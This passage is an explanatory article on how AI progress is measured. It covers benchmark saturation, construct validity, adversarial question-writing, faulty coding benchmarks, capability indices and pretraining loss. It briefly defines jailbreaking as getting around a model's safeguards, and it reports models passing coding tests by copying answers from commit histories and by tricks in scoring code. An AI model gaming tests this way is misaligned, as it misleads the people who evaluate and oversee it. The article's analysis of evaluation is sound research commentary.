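# AI progress that is hard to measure: fixed benchmarks and expert-made counterexamples

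## What benchmarks measure and what it means to test by counterexample

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. Researchers give each model the same tasks, score the answers by the same rule and compare the results. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers and investors use them to judge how fast the field is moving. But researchers disagree about whether a rising score means models are becoming more able and whether a flat score means progress has stalled. They also disagree about a proposed alternative, in which people, often experts, write questions intended to make a model fail. The failures, or the difficulty of finding them, then serve as the measure.

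Benchmarks have steered AI research as well as measured its progress. In 2012, a neural network's clear win on ImageNet, an image-classification test, set off the deep-learning boom, as Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts.

### The parts of a benchmark

One task in *SuperGLUE*, a test of English comprehension (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), gives the model a short passage about Barq's root beer, which the Coca-Cola Company bottles, and asks whether the drink is a Pepsi product. The correct answer in the answer key is "No." A scoring rule turns the model's answers into a number, in this case the share that match the key. SuperGLUE has eight sets of questions in several formats, and its makers weight the eight scores equally in the average because they had no fair basis for weighting them differently. Readers most easily overlook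 the test conditions: the instructions the model receives, the tools it may use, how long it may work and how many tries it gets. A fixed benchmark keeps its tasks and scoring rule the same from model to model, but the conditions can still differ.

Benchmarks are meant to measure an underlying ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as its example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Models give short answers to the problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key. We can only infer from those matches that a model can reason mathematically, and the score alone cannot verify the inference. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that no general proof can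 link a particular dataset to the abstract skill it is meant to represent, and that designers can only strengthen the link.

### Why a score is not a capability

A benchmark score records how a model did on one test under one set of conditions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a score can understate or overstate a model's capability, meaning what the model can do. An agent (a model that works through a job in many steps, using software tools) may be able to finish the job but fail because a CAPTCHA or a rate limit stopped it. Another may do well because the test questions, or close paraphrases of them, had leaked into its training data. Researchers often report benchmark results and capabilities as if they were the same thing, a habit that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*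 (2026) aims to correct.

A swimming club can illustrate what goes wrong. Suppose that it tests its members on one length of a heated indoor pool.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Suppose a swimming club tests people in a pool and claims to have found out who could swim ashore from a capsized boat. The test has poor construct validity because the pool has no waves or cold water, and the swimmers aren't weighed down by wet clothes. Bean and colleagues give the real example of an exam that people take without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's success on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4 percent of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

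Elicitation is the effort, budget, tools and prompting that testers use to get a model's best performance. With too little of it, a model may look weaker than it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a gain of up to twentyfold on a cybersecurity benchmark after testers let the model use tools and reason step by step, among other changes. The same paper acknowledges that elicitation has no clear stopping point, since further improvement is always possible. Gringras and Salahshoor argue in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a capability claim that omits the test settings is really a claim about one configuration. In their audit of published evaluations, only 21.2 percent of full-text articles on reasoning models (which can write out intermediate steps before answering) disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

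A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Similarly, if every swimmer in a squad can finish a length, testing whether they can finish it won't show who is strongest or whether anyone has improved since last year. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that the evidence suggests is attainable. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human level, because two models above that level may still differ measurably. If the top models tie far below the highest attainable score, the paper calls this stagnation instead. Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest attainable score, which is called the test's noise ceiling. If five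 keyed answers in a hundred are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 95.

### How the language tests wore out

Researchers began looking for another kind of test because language benchmarks were losing their use so quickly. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine English-understanding tasks, kept some of the answers private and found that even their best model scored fairly low. OpenAI's GPT then reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2, and by early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above an estimate of 87.1 for non-expert people. SuperGLUE replaced it with harder tasks, chosen to leave BERT well short of human performance. It lasted little longer. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that the language model of that name scored 89.9 on December 29, 2020, against 89.8 for people. By comparison, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues,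 2019) says that reaching human-level performance took about fifteen years on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, and about seven on ImageNet. Some researchers responded with harder exams, eventually including the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Nie and colleagues instead paid people to write questions that a current model would get wrong, and Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, built an open platform for the same purpose.

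### What "adversarial example" means

An adversarial example, in the older and better-known sense, is an altered input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described small changes, chosen to mislead a model as much as possible, that make it give a wrong answer with high confidence. In the standard illustration, a change too slight for anyone to see makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change can be visible, as long as someone designed the input to cause a mistake.

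Language testers use the term "adversarial example" for a valid question that someone wrote or kept because a particular model gets it wrong, rather than for an input that has been tampered with. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) adds the condition that people must still be able to answer the question, which makes it worth asking. One item from Nie and colleagues starts with a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The model has to decide whether a further statement follows from the story, contradicts it or does neither. The writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. Two other people confirmed that it follows, but the model answered "neither".

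In adversarial data collection, people write questions while a model, called the target model, answers them, and researchers keep the questions it gets wrong. In adversarial filtering, researchers give the target model existing questions and discard those it answers correctly. (Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for both.) With either method, the contents of the test depend on which model was the target.

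Testing by counterexample is different from trying to make a model misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards so that it produces harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. A successful jailbreak reveals something the model can do that its developer didn't want it to do, whereas the goose question reveals something the model could not do, at least on that try. Red-teaming is a looser term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) limits it to attempts to draw out harmful, unsafe or policy-violating behavior, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes the search for a system's limitations, which would include much of what the goose question's author was doing.

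### Three uses of a failure

Someone who finds a failure may want to use it to refute a claim, estimate how often the model fails, or rank the model against others. These uses require very different evidence.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that a model always gets something right, provided the question is valid and the critic's own answer is correct. If someone claims that a model always multiplies two-digit numbers correctly, a single wrong product disproves the claim. It doesn't matter how the critic found the counterexample or how long the search took.

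To estimate a model's error rate, a researcher has to state which questions the rate covers, sample them without regard to whether the model answers correctly, and count both right and wrong answers. A collection of failures leaves out the right answers. If a model errs on a share $p$ of some kind of question, a person who tries $n$ independent questions of that kind will find at least one error with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of one in a thousand, three thousand tries give about a 95 percent chance of finding an error. A patient critic will therefore nearly always find one, and that error looks the same whether the model errs once in a thousand questions or once in three. GLUE includes a hand-picked set of sentence pairs for diagnosing errors, but warns that results on this set are not expected to reflect overall performance.

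Adversarial data collection can still yield a rate if researchers log every attempt. The verified error rate is the share of human attempts that fool the target model and that other people confirm as valid. For Nie and colleagues, it was about 18 percent in the first round. This rate measures how often those writers fooled that model, whose error rate on ordinary questions could be much lower.

Ranking models requires a common set of questions that favors none of them. Suppose that models A and B each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and miss a different ten. They tie on the full set, but on the ten that A missed, A scores zero and B scores 100 percent. The result reverses on the ten that B missed. Bowman and Dahl note that anyone could build such a test, consisting entirely of a model's errors, for any imperfect model. Researchers disagree mainly about how much of this distortion remains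 when they use several target models and repeat the search for errors over many rounds.

### Four views, and where they part

Some researchers think benchmarks understate progress, either because incidental obstacles and small budgets keep models from performing as well as they can (Kapoor and colleagues) or because published evaluations tend to test models that newer ones have already surpassed (Gringras and Salahshoor). Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) think benchmarks overstate it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* compares tests of "general" ability to a storybook museum that claims to hold everything in the world in a finite number of rooms. Kiela and colleagues, like Nie and colleagues before them, think people should look for models' failures, so that the test gets harder as the models get better. Bowman and Dahl reply that selecting examples because a model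 failed on them guarantees low scores and obscures the abilities a benchmark ought to measure.

The same people often hold more than one of these views. Kapoor and colleagues think that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what models can do. Kiela and colleagues assume that standard tests overstate models' abilities. Bowman and Dahl agree that those tests are broken, but want to repair them and keep them static. Some of the disagreement may also come from people using scores for different purposes. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a policy researcher and a machine-learning researcher who talk past each other because one wants a benchmark to certify that a system is ready for use and the other wants it to guide research.

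Open-ended tasks make the disagreement sharper. These are tasks whose goal or success nobody can fully specify in advance or grade automatically, such as running a business. Most benchmarks so far have tested narrower work like fixing bugs and solving math problems, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) observes, and Kapoor and colleagues propose to supplement them with "open-world evaluations", a few long, realistic tasks that people judge by close reading. The four views part on these questions:

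- When the best scores stop rising, have the models stopped improving, or has the test stopped registering it?
- Does success on tasks that someone could specify and grade carry over to work that nobody can?
- When an expert's answer key and a model disagree, how often is the expert the one in error?
- What does a single published failure establish about the model that produced it, and does any of that hold for the next model?
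- If people need more time and more attempts to find a failure than they did a year ago, has the model become more able, or have the hunters, their pay or the rules changed?
- Can a handful of long tasks, run once or twice each, tell us more about open-ended ability than thousands of short questions?

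## The view that benchmarks understate progress: how a fixed test stops registering gains

The best scores on a benchmark can level off while models are still improving. No model can score above 100 percent, so even if models improve at a steady rate, their scores will eventually flatten out.

### Why the last few points come slowly

Test designers often describe the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve:

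$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

A model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty. If its ability then rises by one unit a year, its score on questions of that difficulty will go to 73 percent, then 88, 95, 98 and 99.3. The first year adds 23 points and the fifth adds about one, although the model improved by the same amount in both. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, which spreads the gains over a wider range of ability, but scores still level off near the top.

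Small gains near the top of the scale are also hard to tell from luck. Suppose two models with true accuracies of 96 and 98 percent each take a 500-question test. We would expect the better model to make half as many errors, 10 instead of 20. Yet the gap between their scores is only about 1.9 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that gap), and researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real. In the middle of the scale, the same difference in ability would separate scores of 50 and 67 percent, a gap of more than five standard errors.

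A longer test helps, but the number of questions required rises quickly as scores approach 100 percent. Bowman and Dahl compare a gain from 80 to 81 percent with one from 98 to 98.1 percent. Each removes a twentieth of the errors, but detecting the second takes about twelve times as many questions.

A flat score near the top of a benchmark is weak evidence that progress has stalled and no evidence that it has continued, because the score would be flat in either case. Distinguishing the two requires a test on which scores can still rise.

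### How many tests have run out

To count saturated benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues compared the best model's score with the fifth-best model's on each of 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the two scores by its standard error to get a ratio, $R$, and defined a saturation index as $e^{-R^2}$. The index is 1 when the two models tie, 0.37 when they are one standard error apart and 0.02 when they are two apart. They call saturation high at 0.7 or above. Twenty-nine benchmarks reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

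The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats test size. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so a 500-question test counts as about 22. If the best and fifth-best models scored 98 and 96 percent on such a test, the index would be 0.86, well into the saturated range. With all 500 questions counted, it would be 0.03. When the researchers tried the full count, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order from most to least saturated, but only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ordering is therefore much less sensitive to this choice than the claim that about half of benchmarks are saturated.

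The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the highest score any model has achieved as the ceiling. An exact tie at 30 percent produces the same value as an exact tie at 95 percent. Some of the 29 may be hard tests on which today's models happen to score about the same.

Test size and age were the study's most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger tests were saturated less often, though this is partly due to how the index is calculated, because more questions shrink the standard error. About 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55 percent of those more than five years old. Developers often keep test questions secret so that models can't train on them. Secrecy made no measurable difference in the study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to show that it doesn't help. Asking for free-form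 answers instead of multiple choice made no measurable difference either.

Tests curated by experts resisted saturation better than other tests of similar age. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, had stayed unsaturated for years, for example. But expert curation seems to delay saturation, perhaps not by very much. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the puzzles, and 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems written by experts. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the 99.9 percent came from OpenAI's own harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and keeps its working between steps. With the default harness the score was 62.7 percent, so whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on which score one uses.

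### When the test is wrong

A test can also stop registering gains well below 100 percent, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 for GPT-4, 88.7 for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which puts the highest meaningful score near 93 percent, so GPT-4.1 had only about three points left to gain.

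Coding benchmarks have had worse faults. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem, and the model passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. Progress on it slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *為何 SWE-bench Verified 不再衡量前沿程式設計能力* (2026) ("Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier programming ability"), the Chinese edition of a post published that February, examines the slowdown. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions.

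That is about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. If no sound solution could pass those tasks, the ceiling would be near 84 percent, and the best model was already within about three points of it. The slowdown in scores would then be very weak evidence that the models themselves were improving more slowly.

The ceiling is less strict than this suggests, however. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the top ten agents on the September 2026 leaderboard together solved 91 percent of the tasks. Some of them must have passed tests that reject working solutions. An agent can do that by luck, or because it saw the project's original fix in training. OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that solutions had leaked into training data.

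OpenAI recommended that people switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code for each one, and a researcher, who made the final decision, marked 200 as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and marked 249 as broken. Neither review covered the unflagged tasks, so both counts could be too low.

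OpenAI has an interest in how people see the scores, because its own models compete on this benchmark. But an independent audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks could not be solved fairly, in some cases because a test passed only if the code used the exact class name that the project's maintainers had chosen. OpenAI's figure is higher, but it also includes tasks that were too easy to pass.

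OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Overly strict tests, prompts that omit a requirement, and prompts that point the model in the wrong direction all make good models look worse. Tests that check too little make models look better, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents found it in 4.1 percent. Models had other ways to pass without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes.

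A model scored 80.3 percent, so at least some of the broken tasks could be passed. The audit therefore shows that nobody could tell how much of a gain above roughly 70 percent came from better programming, but not that SWE-Bench Pro understated what models could do.

### What pass/fail grading throws away

Even a test without errors can hide differences between models if it records only whether each attempt passed. Dong and colleagues measured this loss by re-scoring published attempts from eight agent benchmarks. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose problems have no known perfect answer, so entrants look for the best solution they can find. By contest score, the top ten models fall into three statistically distinct groups. When the researchers regraded the same attempts pass/fail, with the median human contestant's score as the pass mark, five models passed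 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten merged into a single group. Nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median human, but the pass/fail grades did not record by how much.

The usual response to a saturated test is to make it harder. When Dong and colleagues raised the pass mark to the contest winner's score, the newest models separated into two groups, but 89 percent of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. A high pass mark can distinguish strong models from one another but not weak ones, and a low mark has the opposite problem, so neither can track progress from weak models to strong ones.

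They propose a graded score instead:

$$s = \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$$

Here $J$ is whatever the task measures, such as a program's speed, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is the result of a human or expert. Suppose the expert doubles a program's speed. A model that also doubles it scores 1, and a model that makes it four times as fast scores 2, because the logarithm makes successive doublings add up. Scores can't go below 0 or above 3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate the average. The graded score therefore has a ceiling too, but only 4 percent of the ALE-Bench attempts hit it, and the graded score restored all three groups.

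The gains that a fixed test misses can be large on individual tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives agents command-line tasks, one of which is to speed up a slow database query. The test checks whether the new query's time meets a threshold, then discards the time. When Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this sort and kept the measurements, three of the four models tied on pass/fail. All three passed a portfolio optimization task every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast.

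But most agent tasks don't measure anything that could serve as a graded score. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks do, and the researchers found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or it isn't. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of each other, compared with 19.2 points in September 2024. Stricter tests reject 17.7 percent of the typical agent's passing solutions, and that share differs between agents by more than the gaps between neighbors on the leaderboard. Better tests and more tasks would help there. Graded scores also didn't help on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where the pass mark was still hard to reach. They separated the leading models less well than pass/fail did.

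Pass/fail grading can hide progress at the bottom of the scale too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, describes a system whose partial-credit score for inserting a tube rose from 4 to 36 as it gained experience, while its success rate stayed at zero.

There is still a good argument for strict grading. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks for coding agents, fails an attempt that misses any critical requirement, even if the rest is excellent. One confident claim that the work doesn't support can be enough to fail it. *sudo L7* compares this to a colleague's report in which one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt everything else. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's work unsupervised would probably want this pass rate. Partial credit, which the benchmark also calculates but leaves off its leaderboard, is more useful for judging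 whether agents have improved since last year.

### What a point is worth

Percentage points are a poor unit of progress even on a sound test. On the logistic curve, going from 85 to 95 percent takes about three times as much added ability as going from 40 to 50. Ten points on one benchmark also have no fixed relation to ten points on another, which makes progress hard to track over several years because few benchmarks stay useful that long.

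The research group Epoch AI tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues (2025), who adapted item response theory, a set of techniques for comparing people who have taken different exams. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

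where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

The method places models on a common scale by using overlaps in the tests they have taken. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling model and a new one have both taken a hard test, the method can compare the old model with the new one even though they have no test in common. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference note on the method, explains that each model therefore needs to have taken only some of the tests. A saturated benchmark remains useful for placing older models, while harder benchmarks are used to place the strongest ones.

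Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025. A year later, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The best score therefore rose 20 points in a year, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but MMLU would not have registered the improvement.

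That doesn't show that the models improved by the same amount over those two stretches. Critics of the index compare it with IQ, where nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Suppose we replace $C$ with $A = e^C$ and rewrite the formula to match. The new formula predicts exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result can favor one version over the other. But if a model's $C$ rises by a steady amount each year, its $A$ grows exponentially, so whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on which one we plot.

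Some findings hold even when scores are rescaled. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. If the change was sudden, any smooth rescaling would still show a kink at that date, with the same ratio between the slopes just before and just after it. But the right rescaling could turn a gradual speed-up into a straight line, and with a limited number of leading models it is difficult to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

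Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked at four measures, including the index, and three showed a speed-up. The fourth came from WeirdML, in which models try to solve unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fit its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have focused their recent training on this kind of work. If so, the index partly reflects how closely its benchmarks match what developers train for, which is part of the case that benchmarks overstate progress.

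Combining tests does not remove the ceiling altogether, either. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Under the logistic formula, a higher capability estimate always fits a perfect score better, so the result can show that the model is above a certain level but not how far above. The index can measure the strongest models only as long as people keep writing tests that those models sometimes fail.

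### Prediction loss

One measure doesn't need anyone to write harder questions. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of

$$-\log P(\text{the token that actually came next})$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so lower is better for both. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37 percent on a typical (geometric) average. At 0.76 the figure is 47 percent.

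Next-token prediction is scored against the text itself, with no pass mark. Each token adds a little graded information, so small improvements show up clearly in a large enough sample. The loss can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, but today's models are still lowering it.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI companies should use this measure to compare their models and agree on safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures, measured on a fixed set of internal code that the company had kept out of training. The main figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major new results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

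*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, though, and few of them came after the change. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) collects other doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, GPT-4o's loss would look worse than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, partly because the test consists of code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the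 test set is small.

Some evidence goes against Ord's explanation. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 models with public weights on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and got similar results with all three. But he couldn't run OpenAI's models, whose curve is the one in dispute.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied with his own company's loss curve and a list of objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems and get rewards for good results. Pretraining loss doesn't register any of this. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary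 of the post, reproduces some of his figures. The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3, a reasoning model. The index has the weaknesses of any such scale, and this version relies mostly on private benchmarks, so outsiders can't check it or compare its values with Epoch AI's. *Epoch AI*, a companion to the note on the index, warns against that comparison. But the gaps are too large for the choice of scale to explain, and no rescaling would change the order of GPT-4.5 and o3.

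OpenAI's curve also fails to register gains. As thezvi observes, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in between. The curve has no visible upper limit, yet anyone who had followed only this measure would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

Ivanov estimated that prediction loss misses about half of recent progress. Across his 19 models, Epoch index scores at equal loss still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models were improving overall. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

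Kaplan's other objections matter most if governments or companies use loss to set a limit. Developers could change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A cap on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports.

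Loss has a natural unit, but nobody knows how to tell which abilities a given loss will produce. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

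## The view that benchmarks understate progress: why gains in open-ended and new work escape the test

Every benchmark described so far consists of tasks that someone could write down and grade. Nobody can do this for much of the work people would like to give AI. A model could become much better at choosing which research question to pursue without raising most benchmark scores, because those benchmarks don't test that skill.

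### What a task needs to enter a benchmark

METR runs the best-known test of how long a task AI agents can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. This makes them fair to both the models and the people METR hires for comparison, but unlike most jobs. Employees rely on earlier conversations and their knowledge of a project, and they have to deal with other people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that it sometimes isn't clear what needs doing, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

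Quality control removes more of this messiness. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it dropped 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the description was confusing, a model could pass by a trick, or the scoring code had errors (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Those are good reasons to fix a test, but confusing instructions are also common in many jobs.

Human graders can judge messier work, but they are slow and expensive. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the commonly reported results come from a version that a language model grades.

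Benchmarks that leave out messy work can understate how much models have improved, even though they probably make today's models look more capable than they are. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole than when an automatic check scored it. But a model that goes from hopeless to mediocre at messy work has improved a lot, and a benchmark that contains only tidy work can't measure that improvement.

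### Obstacles, budgets and averages

Even when a benchmark includes the right task, a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or the model's own usage policy can stop an agent. This is more likely on longer tasks. If each of a job's 20 steps has a 3 percent chance of being blocked this way, an agent that can do every step will finish the job only 54 percent of the time. A more capable agent would do no better unless it also learned to get past the obstacles.

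The software that connects a model to its tools can have a similar effect. METR ran the same tasks on its old and new systems, and two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the new one.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest letting a person clear incidental obstacles, which is practical for one long run but not for hundreds. The helper may also contribute some of the ability being tested, so they ask testers to document every intervention. Whether an obstacle is incidental depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that wants an agent to book travel on ordinary websites should count a blocked page as a failure, because the agent will meet them there too.

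Budgets limit what benchmarks can include. Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run, at a cost of about $20,000. A benchmark of 300 such projects would cost about $6 million for each model tested. Designers therefore choose cheaper tasks and cap the computation a model may use. The benchmark then gives a zero both to a model that would succeed with ten times the budget and to one that would never succeed.

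Average scores also don't show what a model can do when it is given many attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2 percent of its attempts has an average score of 2 percent on that problem, but it has a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once in 200 independent attempts. This matters most where success is easy to recognize, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It matters less for business plans, because someone would still have to find the good one among the 200.

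Repeated attempts don't always help, either. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would clearly help with the tasks that had mixed results, but might do nothing for the ones it always failed.

Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best a model can do because an ability that now requires favorable conditions may soon be common. They warn that one success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go, and recommend also reporting measures such as the success rate per dollar.

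### A recipe for hard tests that no longer works

Designers of reasoning benchmarks used to choose tasks with four properties: they consisted only of text, experts could do them within several hours, the answers were easy to grade, and experts did better than AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had all four and stayed useful for a surprisingly long time before models saturated it. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham argues that this approach is obsolete and that designers now have to give up at least one of the four properties.

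One option is to use pictures. Burnham and his colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled them and asked models to find the step in the manual that first used each part. The top models got about 40 percent right. People can probably do it in well under half an hour, although Burnham based this estimate on only a few informal trials.

Designers can also make tasks longer, such as by having a model play a strategy card game many times in a row to see whether it improves with practice. Or they can set problems that no expert has solved but whose solutions a computer can check. Burnham's remaining option is to accept work that is hard to grade and use judges from professions that already have them. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work, and Burnham suggests that law reviews and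 short-story contests could judge AI work in the same way.

Only this last option covers the work that benchmarks leave out. The others let designers keep answers that a program can check, which makes the tests cheaper to run but also leaves them vulnerable to what happened to GPQA. The same may already have happened to ARC-AGI, which Burnham listed in May 2026 as arguably an example of the visual kind.

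### Progress that most people couldn't see

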